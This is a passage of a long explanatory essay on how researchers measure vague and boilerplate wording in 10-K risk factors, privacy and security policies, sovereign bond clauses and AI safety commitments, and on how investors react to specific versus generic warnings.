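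*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) applied several of these measures to 75,991 annual reports from 10,452 US companies between 1996 and 2013. Nearly everything that critics complain about got worse over that period.

| Feature | How they counted it | Median report, all years | Change from 1996 to 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Words | 37,370 | From about 23,000 to almost 50,000 |
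| Repetition within a report | Words in sentences that recur word for word | 6% of the text | From about 800 words to almost 3,300 |
| Boilerplate | Words in sentences with four-word phrases common across companies that year | 29% of the text | Number of words roughly tripled |
| Reuse from last year | Words in sentences with eight-word phrases from the company's previous report | 67% of the text | Number of words roughly tripled |
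| Specificity | Names and figures per 1,000 words | 51 | Fell |
| Informative numbers | Numbers per 1,000 words, leaving out dates and section numbers | 18 | Fell |

Since boilerplate tripled while length a little more than doubled, its share of the typical report grew by about 40%. After controlling for factors such as company size, debt and losses, Dyer and colleagues estimated that specificity fell by about 0.74 names and figures per 1,000 words each year. A longer report can score lower on this measure and still contain more detail. If a report grew from 23,000 to 50,000 words while its score fell from 58 to 45 per 1,000, the number of names and figures would rise from about 1,330 to 2,250, but an investor would have to read about 22 words to find each one instead of 17.

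Dyer and colleagues used a topic model to find out what the extra words were about. A topic model is a program that groups words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. "Actuarial", for instance, appears with other words about pensions. People still have to choose the number of topics and name them. The researchers tried models with between 10 and 400 topics and found little improvement in fit beyond 150. They then showed research assistants sets of six words, five from one topic and one intruder. The assistants agreed with the program about which word was the intruder more often for the 150-topic model than for models with 200 or 250 topics.

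Virtually all of the growth in length came from three of the 150 topics: asset valuation, internal controls over financial reporting, and risk factors. Discussion of each topic jumped when a new rule on it took effect. For risk factors, that rule introduced Item 1A. Passages on these three topics were also more repetitive and less specific than the rest. Companies often wrote about a rule's subject even when the rule mattered less to them, and they tended to do so in particularly generic terms, though less so for asset valuation.

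Measures of lawsuit risk and business complexity explained little of the trend, which counts against the view that 10-Ks became more generic mainly because companies grew more afraid of being sued. Liability may still have contributed, because a mandatory section gives every company new statements to defend, even those with no unusual risk of a lawsuit. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of “The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure”*, warned against drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in such a broad study. The increase in length is the safest finding, since counting words requires no judgment about what is generic.

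### Measures built for promises

All of these scores rate a document as a source of information. Some researchers have instead scored how definite a company's commitments and rules are.

Julia Bingler and colleagues designed a cheap-talk index for what companies write about climate change. A language model identifies the passages that contain commitments and labels each one specific or non-specific. The index is the share labeled non-specific. A company with 20 commitments, 15 of them non-specific, scores 0.75. It could lower its score to zero by deleting those 15, without promising anything more.

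Research on privacy policies offers a narrower question that is easier to answer. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (2018) takes the passages about sharing data with third parties and calculates:

specificity = 1 − (passages that leave the third party unspecified ÷ all such passages)

If four passages out of ten do not identify the recipient, the policy scores 0.6. This score is a closer measure of checkability than a count of names, because a name only helps if it answers the question being asked. However, the scores depend on an automated classifier, and the researchers judged that checking them by hand was not suitable. *Analyzing Privacy Policies Using Contextual Integrity Annotations* (2018) looked for discretionary language, such as "as needed" and "as appropriate", in two versions of Facebook's policy. Modal words such as "may" were the most common kind of vagueness, affecting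 close to 45% of the described data transfers in both versions.

Rostami and Karlsson (2024), in *Qualitative content analysis of actionable advice in information security policies*, started from words of obligation. An employee who sees "must" in a security policy expects an instruction, so they measured how often that expectation fails:

Keyword Loss of Specificity = keyword uses that give no actionable advice ÷ all keyword uses

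They searched the policies of 15 Swedish public agencies for nine keywords, including the Swedish words for "must", "shall", "should" and "never". "Passwords must not be given over the phone" counted as actionable, but "All staff must exercise caution when using e-mail" did not, because employees would have to guess what caution involves. Of 890 sentences, 596 were not actionable, giving a pooled score of 0.669. The best policy scored 0.143 and the worst 0.922. "Must" was the least reliable keyword, with a loss of 79%.

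The two researchers divided the sentences between them and discussed the doubtful ones, so another pair might have classified some of them differently. They also judged each sentence alone, although the next one may explain what "caution" means. The test misses policy instructions telling staff to "keep in mind" some danger, because that phrase is not on the list.

The score can depend heavily on where that line is drawn. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) applied the measure to 48 reports from eight online tools that developers can use to find out which duties they have under the European Union's AI Act. They found no instruction in 168 of the 220 sentences with a keyword, which gives a pooled score of 0.764. In one such sentence, the user was told to follow the transparency obligations in a particular article of the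 Act, but not how. When the researchers also counted statements of a legal duty as actionable, the score for the same reports dropped to 0.150.

Tao and colleagues also measured hedging, as the share of sentences with at least one of 213 cues such as "may" or "if". The average was 0.65, compared with 0.13 to 0.23 in text collections that linguists had used to study hedging. Tao and colleagues caution that much of that text is scientific prose, which serves a different purpose, and that some hedging is right when a tool lacks the facts. The tools that hedged least did not give the clearest instructions, so a low hedging score does not show that advice is usable.

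Language models could in principle judge meaning, whereas these methods only match words. But *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) warns that a model asked about a privacy policy may simply repeat a term like "reasonable measures" in its answer, or fail to distinguish a general assurance from a description of what the company does. Anyone who uses a model to score promises would first need to test it on sentences that people have already classified.

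### Scoring two AI safety promises

The same measure, which divides the number of specific items such as names and percentages by the number of words, can be applied to AI safety commitments. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It introduced the team in a sentence that named the two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised them "20% of the compute we've secured to date". The sentence has 32 words, two personal names and one percentage, so it scores 3/32, or 0.094, well above the 0.054 average for risk factor sections. The score would be higher if the program also counted the four-year goal in the same sentence.

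This detail was of almost no use to outsiders. OpenAI had not said how much computing power it had secured, so they could not calculate what 20% of it was, and only the company could see which team was using it.

In the same month, seven AI companies agreed with the White House on a set of voluntary commitments. One was to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases" within the scope of the agreement. This commitment contains no named person, place or organisation, and no amount or date, so it scores zero. Yet anyone can check whether a company that has released a major model has published a report on it. People could argue about whether a minor release is "significant", but hardly about a flagship model.

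The other measures would not correct the ranking. A keyword search for "must", "shall" or "should" would miss both promises, and neither contains a "may" that would count toward a hedging score. The promises differ in whether outsiders can see the facts.

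## How standard wording spreads and persists

Lawyers often copy wording from documents that other lawyers had copied, whereas the theories of vagueness assume that someone chose it. A sentence can therefore spread through thousands of filings even though few of the companies had a particular reason to be vague, and it can stay there long after it has stopped being useful.

### From one clause to a standard

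Suppose a lawyer preparing a software company's IPO writes a new warning about cyberattacks. SEC staff send back questions about the prospectus, as they do for every IPO, but none about the warning. Two years later there is an attack, shareholders sue, and the judge dismisses the case. The lawyer's firm keeps the prospectus on file, and a junior lawyer with a similar client starts from it. The company's audit firm adds the warning to its own collection, and lawyers elsewhere find it in the SEC's public database. Eventually investors expect to see the warning, and a software company that left it out would have to explain why. By then, few of the people using it know who wrote it or what problem it first addressed.

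A company's lawyers rarely write its prospectus from scratch, according to McClane's *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019). They start with text from recent offerings in the same industry, then revise it in meetings with managers and bankers as they learn more about the company.

To measure how much wording IPO prospectuses share, McClane compared 2,751 of them from 1996 to 2015 with others that companies in the same industry had filed in the preceding year. The average cosine similarity was 47% for whole documents, 32% for risk factors and 15% for business descriptions. McClane reads these scores as shares of identical text, which overstates the copying. By the same method, "The company produces automobiles" scores about 57% against a sentence about a company that makes aircraft and satellites. The scores are more useful for comparing sections, and they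 suggest that risk factors have about twice as much in common as business descriptions do.

### Learning benefits and network benefits

Lawyers have good reasons to reuse wording. Kahan and Klausner (1997), in *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting*, distinguished two kinds of benefit. Learning benefits come from past use, because courts, regulators and other lawyers have already tested the clause and its faults are known. Network benefits come from other companies using the clause now and in future. Investors need to work out its meaning only once, and a ruling in one company's lawsuit may settle that meaning for every company that uses it.

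Either benefit can keep a poor clause in use. Suppose a better clause would save each company $20,000, but the first to use it must spend $200,000 drafting it and defending it in court. The first company would lose $180,000, while 50 others that copied the clause would gain $1 million in total, so each company would rather wait for another to go first.

Network benefits can keep companies from adopting a better clause even if it costs nothing to write. Suppose the old clause is worth $50,000 to each company for its wording alone, and the new one $80,000. Either clause is worth up to $100,000 more, in proportion to the share of other companies using it. While everyone uses the old clause, it is worth $150,000 to each company, and a company that switches alone gets only $80,000. If all of them switched, each would get $180,000. A company gains by switching only if more than 35% of the others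 have already switched.

Kahan and Klausner's earlier article, *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting* (1996), gives other causes of standard wording that have less to do with the quality of the clause. Lawyers' interests can differ from their clients', and people tend to copy others and to prefer what they already have.

McClane's data suggest that the learning benefits in IPOs are modest. Legal fees averaged about $850,000 and were about $65,000 lower for a prospectus with 10% more boilerplate. But companies that used more boilerplate did not complete their offerings faster, amend their prospectuses less or face less scrutiny from the SEC, though tested wording should help with all three.

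Lawyers may reuse familiar text even when the rules are new. Overlap in wording between prospectuses fell in several sections after the SEC's plain English rule took effect in October 1998, then began rising again in 2003, as companies started to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's many disclosure requirements. McClane thinks lawyers may have copied wording that had already passed review, though the data cannot confirm this.

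### A clause that nobody could explain

The best-documented case of a clause that outlasted its meaning is the *pari passu* ("in equal step") clause in sovereign bonds, which governments sell to borrow money. Nearly all sovereign bonds contain this clause, which promises that they will rank equally with the government's other unsecured debts. When a company goes bankrupt, creditors of equal rank share what is left in proportion to what it owes them. But nobody can liquidate a government, so it is hard to say what the promise adds.

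In 1996 Peru agreed new terms with a number of its creditors. Elliott Associates, a hedge fund that held some of the old debt, rejected the terms and in September 2000 persuaded a Brussels court to block Peru's payments to the creditors who had accepted them. Elliott argued that debts ranked equally must be paid equally. *A Story of Sticky Boilerplate Begins in Brussels*, the opening chapter of a book on the case by Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott, recounts how Elliott's expert witness argued that someone who has borrowed from Tom, Dick and Harry cannot pay Tom and Dick in full and leave Harry whatever remains. The judge heard only Elliott's side, and Peru settled to avoid defaulting on its new bonds.

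Most specialists thought the court had misread the clause, but its wording now carried a risk of lawsuits. A sentence or two could have clarified it. *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2013) reports that more than 90% of the contracts issued afterwards did not try to. The wording even moved closer to Elliott's reading. By the 2000s, nearly half of new bonds used language that arguably promised equal payment, according to Credit Slips' *Argentina's (not so) unusual pari passu clause* (2012).

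Gulati and Scott interviewed over 200 lawyers in New York, London, Frankfurt and Paris about why they kept the old wording. Some said that a court would treat a new clause as an admission that the old ones meant what Elliott claimed. Others said that investors would pay less for bonds with unfamiliar terms. Gulati and Scott compared the answers with the contracts, checked the first explanation against case law and the second against bond prices, and concluded that no existing theory of why clauses persist fitted their findings.

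Richard Moorhead's review of the book for Jotwell (2013) points out that leaving the clause unclarified could also look like an admission, since a court could just as well take it as acceptance of the Brussels ruling. A firm defending the old wording would also need a plausible account of what it meant, and the firms did not have one.

Gulati and Scott blame the business model of large law firms, which depends on completing many deals quickly and gives nobody a reason to spend unbilled hours on an old clause. The book's title comes from a lawyer whose firm had software that let a junior colleague produce a contract in three and a half minutes. Another lawyer told them, "Most of what we mark up and send round, we don't understand at all."

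Lawyers' accounts of their own work are not entirely reliable, though. Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati (*Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu*, 2010) looked more closely at about two dozen of the most senior people interviewed. When asked why the pari passu clause had not changed, nearly all of them talked about where it came from. Some said it stopped governments from reserving customs or mining revenues for favoured lenders. Others said lawyers had copied it by mistake from corporate bonds in the late 1980s and 1990s. The researchers checked these stories against contracts spanning almost 200 years and found that none of them adequately explained the clause. They also found that lawyers had often tailored the contracts, and so had copied less blindly than the stories suggested.

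Network benefits may explain more than Gulati and Scott allowed. *If Boilerplate Could Talk* (2019) reports interviews with more than 100 officials responsible for the bonds of 28 countries. The officials often cared more about whether a term was "market standard" than about its content, because an unusual term might worry investors or make the bonds harder to trade.

In 2012 a US appeals court held that the clause barred Argentina from paying its other bondholders while leaving out those who had refused its terms. In *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (2017), Stephen Choi and colleagues found that meaningful revisions to the clause began only in late 2014, about 14 years after the Brussels ruling. Governments had issued trillions of dollars of bonds with the uncorrected clause in the few years since the New York courts took up the question.

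A later study of other financial contracts, *Revising Boilerplate* (Choi, Scott and Gulati, 2019), found that widespread change depends on industry-wide events that lead lawyers to expect others to revise their clauses soon too. The 35% threshold in the example would predict this, since a company has a reason to switch if it expects enough others to switch.

### The templates of law and audit firms

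Copying a contract can spread its omissions as easily as its wording. In 2007 Huron Consulting bought three companies for a total of $155 million. Each company had a different law firm, but the three contracts were nearly identical because Huron's lawyers had supplied the template. All three specified Illinois law but not which court would hear a dispute. *Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts* (Nyarko, 2019) found the same omission in more than half of about 500,000 contracts that companies reported to the SEC between 2000 and 2016.

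Whether a contract named a court depended almost entirely on the template of the law firm that wrote the first draft. The usual practice of the firm on the other side made no measurable difference. Nyarko also studied companies that had to find new lawyers after their law firms collapsed, and found no evidence that companies chose firms because their templates suited them.

Auditors also pass wording between companies. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* cites work by Jeff McMullin (2016) suggesting that companies copy their peers' disclosures extensively, and that sharing an audit firm drives this copying. An audit director at one of the four largest accounting firms told the paper's researchers that his firm labels and stores risk factors from 10-Ks, then uses them as a reference when helping clients write their own. He said it also stores the SEC's comment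 letters, which lets it estimate how likely a client's text is to attract one. This is one person's account of one firm, but such a system would favour wording that the SEC has not commented on.

*Auditor benchmarking of client disclosures* provides more direct evidence. It used records of which companies' filings auditors opened in the SEC's database, and found that clients' footnotes became more like those of the companies their auditors had looked up. The finding may not hold for risk factor sections, though, because far fewer accounting rules apply to them than to footnotes to the accounts.

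Law firms' influence on boilerplate in IPO prospectuses is less clear. McClane found that some firms used less boilerplate than others, but the amount was almost unrelated to a firm's experience or market share. The risk factors in Wayfair's prospectus had a boilerplate score of 50%, compared with an average of about 35% for its law firm's offerings since 2010. The same firm's documents can evidently differ considerably, so the client or the circumstances of the deal must also matter.

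### When copying helps

Looking at other companies' documents can improve a disclosure. *Disclosure Benchmarking by Lawyers* (Drake, McMullin and colleagues, 2026) found that the more lawyers consulted earlier filings while preparing an IPO, the more smoothly the SEC's review went and the less likely the prospectus was to lead to a lawsuit. Careful lawyers may do more research, so the research may not be the only cause. The result is also compatible with McClane's less favourable view of boilerplate, because a lawyer can read ten prospectuses and then write a better one. Similarly, companies whose auditors consulted other companies' filings broke their accounts down in more detail.

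How useful copied wording is to investors depends largely on whether each company has to add its own details. Suppose one manufacturer discloses the share of its parts that comes from its largest supplier and the date the contract ends. If its competitors copy that format, each must fill in its own figures, and investors can compare them. But companies can copy "we depend on a limited number of suppliers" without adding anything, and since the sentence is true of nearly all of them, investors learn very little from it about any one company.

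A sentence can also gradually lose its meaning as it is repeated. Stephen Choi, Gulati and Scott call a clause with no recoverable meaning a "contractual black hole". Drahozal (2024), in *Third-Party Boilerplate Providers and Contractual Black Holes*, considers whether this could also happen to templates from trade associations, which are more likely than law firms to be non-profit and to offer industry-standard terms. The owner of a template can correct it for everybody, but no one can do this when each lawyer copies the last deal, as Adams on Contract Drafting's *The Form Is Copy-and-Pasted, and So Is Everything Else* argues they mostly do.

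### Shared wording in AI safety frameworks

AI safety frameworks have much in common. Of the twelve developers whose frameworks METR compared in December 2025, eleven covered chemical or biological weapons, and all described safeguards for deployment. Some phrases match closely. OpenAI and Microsoft both set their "Critical" threshold at the point where a model helps an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat".

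The frameworks grew out of one proposal and a joint pledge, so similar documents would be expected even if neither company had copied the other. The frameworks also offer little of the learning benefit that lawyers see in old clauses, because they are too new for disputes to have tested their wording.

The frameworks also differ in places where a common standard would help. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, and Microsoft's "medium-skilled actor" has a science or engineering education. These terms may well describe the same people, but a reader comparing the thresholds has to work that out. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five of the most established frameworks with international risk management standards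 and found that the frameworks increasingly share a broad structure but differ in their terms, processes and implementation.

They also found that developers' frameworks often do not define risk, justify their choice of thresholds or explain how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. Several frameworks also leave the company to decide how much protection is enough, but they do so in different words. Anthropic's safeguards are intended to reduce risk to "acceptable levels", OpenAI requires risks to be "sufficiently minimized", and Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards". A program that looks for shared phrases would find no match between these.

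So far, developers share a list of questions more than a set of stock answers, which is the more useful kind of similarity. New disclosure standards may change that. California now requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, and the EU's code of practice calls for measurable risk tiers. Dyer and colleagues found that the SEC's rule on risk factors led companies to write more about risk, but in unusually repetitive terms.

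## How investors respond to specific and generic warnings

In its annual report for 2009, Yahoo named Google, Microsoft, AOL and Facebook as its main competitors. Google listed only types of competitor in its report for the same year, such as general-purpose search engines and social networking sites. Arikan (2021), in *The effect of boilerplate language on nonprofessional investors’ judgments*, uses the two reports to illustrate the choice companies have, and notes that Yahoo later became less specific. Researchers have studied whether such wording changes what investors believe or do by looking at share and option prices, and by running experiments in which people read different versions of the same warning.

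### Does the amount of risk text mean anything?

Campbell and colleagues (2014), whose work Hope and colleagues build on, counted the risk-related words in companies' risk factor sections. They found that what companies wrote was related to the risks they faced, so the sections were not pure boilerplate. Companies with more debt wrote more about debt, and companies with low tax bills wrote more about tax. Companies that used more risk words also had more volatile share prices afterwards, even after the researchers accounted for earlier volatility.

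Bond investors also seem to have learned from risk factor disclosures. Lyle, Riedl and Siano (2021), in *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium*, cite a study by Chiu, Guan and Kim (2018) of credit default swaps, which are contracts that insure lenders against a company's default. In that study, uncertainty about companies' credit risk, measured using these contracts, fell after the SEC required companies to disclose risk factors.

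So the sections do contain some information. But a count of risk words is a poor measure of vagueness, because a heavily indebted company could write three pages about debt that would apply equally to any other heavily indebted company. Investors could also have found the debt on the balance sheet.

### Prices and trading after a filing

Hope and colleagues tested the wording itself, using their score of names and figures per word for 14,865 annual reports. For each report, they measured the share's return over the three trading days centred on the filing and subtracted the return predicted by a standard model of share prices. They counted a 3% fall and a 3% rise as equal movements because specific details could move the price either way. Details about a risk might make it look worse or better than investors had assumed, and investors may also pay more for a share simply because they are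 more certain how risky it is.

The average movement was 4%. The researchers controlled for the report's length, readability and number of risk words, the company's size, debt and past volatility, and the market's reaction to its latest earnings. After these controls, a report with about 8 names and figures per 100 words, instead of the average 5, was associated with an extra movement of 0.08 percentage points. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $800,000 on top of a typical movement of $40 million. Trading volume was also higher by about 2% of its normal level, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

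Kellogg Insight's headline, *Investors Prefer It When Corporations Are Specific about the Risk They Face*, overstates the finding. The effect is small, and the test could not have shown that investors reward specific companies because it ignored the direction of the price change. Earlier work by Campbell and colleagues found that share prices fell more when companies disclosed more risk. In one additional test that did account for direction, Hope and colleagues found that specificity strengthened this pattern.

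The researchers also split the score into its parts and found that dates and sums of money mattered most. The names of people, organisations and places, taken together, had no statistically significant effect, which counts somewhat against the idea that investors learn more from "Microsoft" than from "a supplier".

It also suggests a different explanation for the main result. A company facing a $40 million lawsuit that goes to trial in May will probably mention the amount and the date in its risk factors. Its share price is also more likely to move that week. The lawsuit would then have caused both the specific wording and the price movement, and the price might have moved just as much if the description had been vaguer.

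Hope and colleagues also considered the possibility that companies with specific risk factors simply have more volatile share prices. In a placebo test, they checked whether each company's specificity score from its 2006 report was related to the market's reaction to its reports from 2001 to 2004, which did not yet have to include risk factors. If a lasting trait of the company were responsible, the score should have been related to the earlier reactions too. They found no significant relationship with either prices or trading volume.

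The test is not very decisive, because it used only 4,158 reports. Its estimate for prices is about 3 basis points for the same difference in specificity, with a margin of error of roughly 12 basis points either way, so the true figure could be zero or the 8 basis points of the main result. In another check, companies whose scores rose from one year to the next also drew larger reactions than before, which is better evidence against a lasting trait as the explanation. Neither check addresses the lawsuit example, because the lawsuit is new that year.

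### Companies with something to hide from rivals

In Verrecchia's theory, companies withhold information that competitors could use. Hope and colleagues used research and development (R&D) spending, as a share of a company's assets, as a proxy for how much it could lose by disclosing such information. As the theory predicts, companies that spent more on R&D wrote slightly less specific risk factors. Risk factors averaged 5.4 names and figures per 100 words, and companies whose R&D spending was higher by 10% of assets had about 0.12 fewer.

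The test did not support other explanations for vague wording either. Companies in industries that attract many lawsuits were not significantly less specific than others. Companies with more debt and more volatile share prices were more specific, perhaps because they had more risks to name, whereas the Grossman and Milgrom argument implies that the safest companies would be the first to give details. All the factors in the model, including industry and year, accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in specificity, so habit and copied wording could explain much of the rest.

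The researchers then split the sample into companies with and without R&D spending. The table shows the extra reaction in each group for the same difference of about 3 names and figures per 100 words.

| | All companies | No R&D spending | Some R&D spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 14,865 | 8,820 | 6,045 |
| Extra price movement (basis points) | 8 | 11 | −1 |
| Extra trading volume (% of normal) | 2 | 3 | 0 |

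Investors seem to respond to specific wording only when companies have few secrets to protect. Hope and colleagues think this is because companies with more secrets have too little incentive to give useful details. For example, a drug company might name the regulator and the date of its last inspection but say nothing about the compound its rivals want to copy. Those details would raise its specificity score without telling investors much.

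However, the gap between the two groups was statistically significant only for trading volume, so the difference in prices could be due to chance. R&D spending is also a crude proxy for a firm's need for secrecy, since a retailer that does no R&D may still want to conceal its supplier terms.

### What analysts did with the details

Share analysts read these reports for a living, so they offer a different test. Since 2007 the investment bank Morgan Stanley has required its analysts to estimate three values for a share a year ahead, one for their main forecast (the base case), one if things go well (the bull case) and one if they go badly (the bear case). The spread between the last two shows how uncertain the analyst is:

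spread = (bull − bear) ÷ base

The average spread in the sample was 63%, which is the spread for a share with a base case of $100, a bull case of $135 and a bear case of $72. If analysts understand companies' risks, the shares they give wider spreads should end up further from the base case.

Hope and colleagues collected 627 of these forecasts by hand, 260 for companies in the most specific fifth of their ranking and 367 for companies in the least specific fifth. Among the most specific companies, a spread 10 percentage points wider was associated with a return about 1.6 points further from the return implied by the base case. Among the least specific, the figure was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The analysts' spreads were therefore informative about risk only when the company had been specific. The analysts also gave the specific companies spreads about 3 points narrower,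 though that difference was only marginally significant.

Kellogg Insight describes this as greater accuracy, which is easy to misread. The analysts were better at telling which shares were hard to predict, but the study does not show that their forecasts were closer to the actual prices. At the average spread, the estimates imply an error about 2 points larger for companies with specific risk factors. The sample is also small and comes from one bank, and these companies may be easier to analyse for other reasons.

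### New, deleted and unchanged warnings

Hope and colleagues studied 2006 to 2011, a period that may have made risk factors look more informative than they are. In *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) compared reactions to unexpected risk disclosures before and after the financial crisis. Share, option and bond prices all responded in 2006–2008, but the responses were significantly weaker in 2009–2014.

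Beatty and colleagues found that the decline came from warnings that were new that year. In the option and bond markets, it also came from warnings that companies had dropped. These findings do not support the explanation that investors had stopped reading warnings that companies repeated every year.

Investors might have become less attentive to new warnings, or the warnings might have become less informative. A separate result favours the second explanation. Beatty and colleagues compared the disclosures with later values of the Altman Z-score, which estimates from a company's accounts how close it is to bankruptcy. After the crisis, the disclosures also predicted that score significantly less well, and the score does not depend on whether investors read the disclosures. According to Lyle and colleagues, the study suggests that companies had become more concerned about lawsuits. That would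 fit the liability explanation better than Hope and colleagues' comparison of industries did, since a general rise in fear of lawsuits could affect every industry.

Investors can also miss information that companies disclose. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) used the full history of US companies' annual and quarterly reports to compare each company's wording with its own earlier wording. Buying shares in companies whose wording had changed little and betting against those whose wording had changed a lot would have earned up to 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year, more than standard adjustments for risk could explain. Changes to the annual report (10-K) also predicted future profits, news announcements and bankruptcies.

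Yet share prices did not react when the changed reports came out, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that investors were not paying attention. If the market takes months to absorb a change in wording, a small reaction in the three-day test may reflect how quickly investors read more than how much information the report contains. The two findings are compatible in any case, because a study of whether prices rise or fall could easily miss an extra 8 basis points of movement in either direction.

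*Lazy Prices* also suggests that repetition can be informative. If companies usually rewrite their reports when something goes wrong, a paragraph that reappears word for word is mildly good news, even if it looks like boilerplate. Investors can learn this only by comparing the report with the previous year's. In Harvard Magazine's *A key to the markets?*, Malloy expects the returns to become less predictable as investors begin comparing reports by computer. Cohen points out that companies could respond by adding more text and moving it around, since no rule limits the length of a report.

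Lyle and colleagues studied changes in the list of risks itself. Each risk factor has its own heading, so they wrote a program to match the headings in a company's report with those from the year before. It treated two headings as the same risk if their wording was more than 85% similar. Companies in the most active fifth added or deleted an average of 15.8 risk factors a year, about half the length of a typical list. Those in the least active fifth added or deleted fewer than one on average.

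The researchers measured investors' uncertainty using the variance risk premium. Option prices depend on how much traders expect the share price to swing, and usually imply larger swings than actually follow. The premium is this excess, which is roughly what traders pay to protect themselves against a change in the risk. It should be higher when they are less certain how risky the company is.

The researchers matched active companies with inactive ones in the same industry and month that were similar in size, debt, volatility and other respects. The premium averaged 0.41 for the active companies and 0.46 for the inactive ones, on a logarithmic scale. If both companies' shares went on to have a volatility of 30%, these premiums would mean that options had been priced for a volatility of about 36.8% and 37.8%, respectively. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it remained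 when the researchers controlled for changes in the length of the section. Length by itself had no significant effect.

This is evidence that investors benefit when companies update their list of risks, but not when they merely write more. It is not evidence about specificity, because a new heading can be as generic as an old one. The result may still be consistent with Beatty and colleagues' finding that new warnings lost their effect, because the data of Lyle and colleagues run from 2006 to 2019 and an average over that period could depend heavily on the early years. Managers who review their risk factors carefully each year may also keep investors better informed in other ways, and matching companies on size and debt would not remove that difference.

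### Experiments with a single warning

In all these studies, companies wrote their own reports, so those that gave specific warnings may have differed from those that gave generic ones in ways the researchers could not see. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning participants to read either specific or generic warnings.

Arikan recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and analysed the answers of 170. Most had invested before or planned to, but they were not professionals. They read about a fictional online travel company, HiddenEscapes, and then saw either a generic or a specific warning about competition. The generic version referred to "other online travel agencies" and to rivals that could reach "certain customers" more easily. The specific version named two rival agencies, described the customers as elderly, and mentioned that a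 competitor had started advertising on television. Some participants had first read a short magazine article about fierce competition among travel agencies.

People who read the specific warning thought the risk was more serious and were less willing to invest than people who read the generic one. This is slightly odd, because the generic warning covered more possible threats. Arikan attributes this to vividness, meaning that people take a danger more seriously when they can picture it. In an earlier experiment, people offered to pay more for flight insurance against death from terrorism than for insurance against death from any cause, even though the second also covers terrorism.

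The effect appeared only among people who had read the magazine article. Arikan interprets this to mean that people need some background knowledge to make use of details. But the difference between those who were given the article and those who weren't may reflect attention more than knowledge. Arikan excluded 25 people who failed to mention competition when asked what the article was about. Only people given the article could fail this check, so it removed about a quarter of that group and left the more careful readers. The comparison between specific and generic warnings within that group is still fair, because the check came before the warning.

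Participants then read that HiddenEscapes had lost market share to competitors and that its revenue and share price had fallen. The table gives their average ratings on an 11-point scale.

| | Specific warning | Generic warning |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of the risk, before the news | 8.35 | 7.73 |
| Surprise at the news | 3.15 | 4.24 |
| Fall in management's credibility after the news | 0.26 | 0.78 |
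| Fall in willingness to invest after the news | 0.83 | 1.34 |

Both groups had rated the managers about equally before the news. The news surprised readers of the generic warning more, and they lowered their ratings of the managers more than readers of the specific warning did. The specific warning thus partly protected the managers' reputation, but the two groups ended up equally unwilling to invest.

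Arikan concludes that generic warnings are less useful for making decisions. That is reasonable for this scenario, but the risk always came true in the experiment, so the more alarming text was bound to look better. If HiddenEscapes had beaten its rivals, the people who read the specific warning would have been the ones who misjudged it. The insurance example shows how vivid details can lead people to exaggerate a danger. An experiment would need to vary the outcome to show which version gives readers the more accurate view.

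### When details reassure

Specific wording does not always put investors off. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* (Yoo and Tan, 2025) reports controlled experiments that varied how specific a warning was and whether it concentrated on the causes of a risk or on its consequences.

Yoo and Tan found that more specific wording made people more willing to invest when a warning was about the causes of a risk and less willing when it was about the consequences. For example, a manufacturer worried about a shortage of parts could be specific about the cause ("Our supplier in Taiwan makes 40% of our chips, and its contract ends in June") or about the consequences ("A shortage would close our Ohio plant and cost us $30 million").

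Their explanation concerns the kind of uncertainty people perceive. Some uncertainty seems knowable, like a question a well-informed person could answer, and some seems random, like the roll of a die. Details about causes made the risk feel more knowable, while details about consequences made it feel less so. An investor who knows when the supplier's contract ends can watch for news of its renewal, but knowing the cost of a closure doesn't help predict one.

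Yoo and Tan's result fits poorly with Arikan's. The details in the HiddenEscapes warning were nearly all about causes, such as who the competitors were and how they might win customers, yet they made people less willing to invest. One possible reason is that naming a rival that advertises on television may make the threat easier to picture without making it easier to predict. The two studies at least show that an adviser needs to know what the details are before telling a company whether "being specific" will help or hurt its share price.

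A company can also be specific about what it is doing to control a risk. Miao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fruitless effort?*, divided nonprofessional investors into three groups. One read nothing about the company's risk management, another read a generic description and the third a specific one. Those who read the specific description judged the company more favourably as an investment than those who read none. The generic description made almost no difference. A second experiment indicated that the benefit did not come simply from the specific text being longer.

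A generic description of a company's precautions may therefore be wasted effort, as the paper's title suggests. AI safety frameworks consist largely of such descriptions, so the result may be more relevant to them than the studies of warnings are. The result also suggests a danger, because the participants could not check whether the precautions existed.

Format may matter as much as wording. The American Accounting Association's *Connecting the Dots* summarises an experiment in which 100 retail investors worked with a realistic, modified 10-K. Giving some of them the kind of summary that the SEC requires for long risk sections did not change their judgments, but linking each risk to the related lines in the accounts did. The links give readers something to compare each warning with, which a summary does not.

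### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

The experiments isolate the effect of wording better than the market studies do, but their conditions exaggerate it. Arikan's participants read a single paragraph about competition and then answered questions about it. In Hope and colleagues' sample, the average risk factor section in 2011 had about 6,000 words and was part of a much longer report. *Lazy Prices* suggests that investors often never reach such a paragraph, in which case its wording cannot alarm or reassure them.

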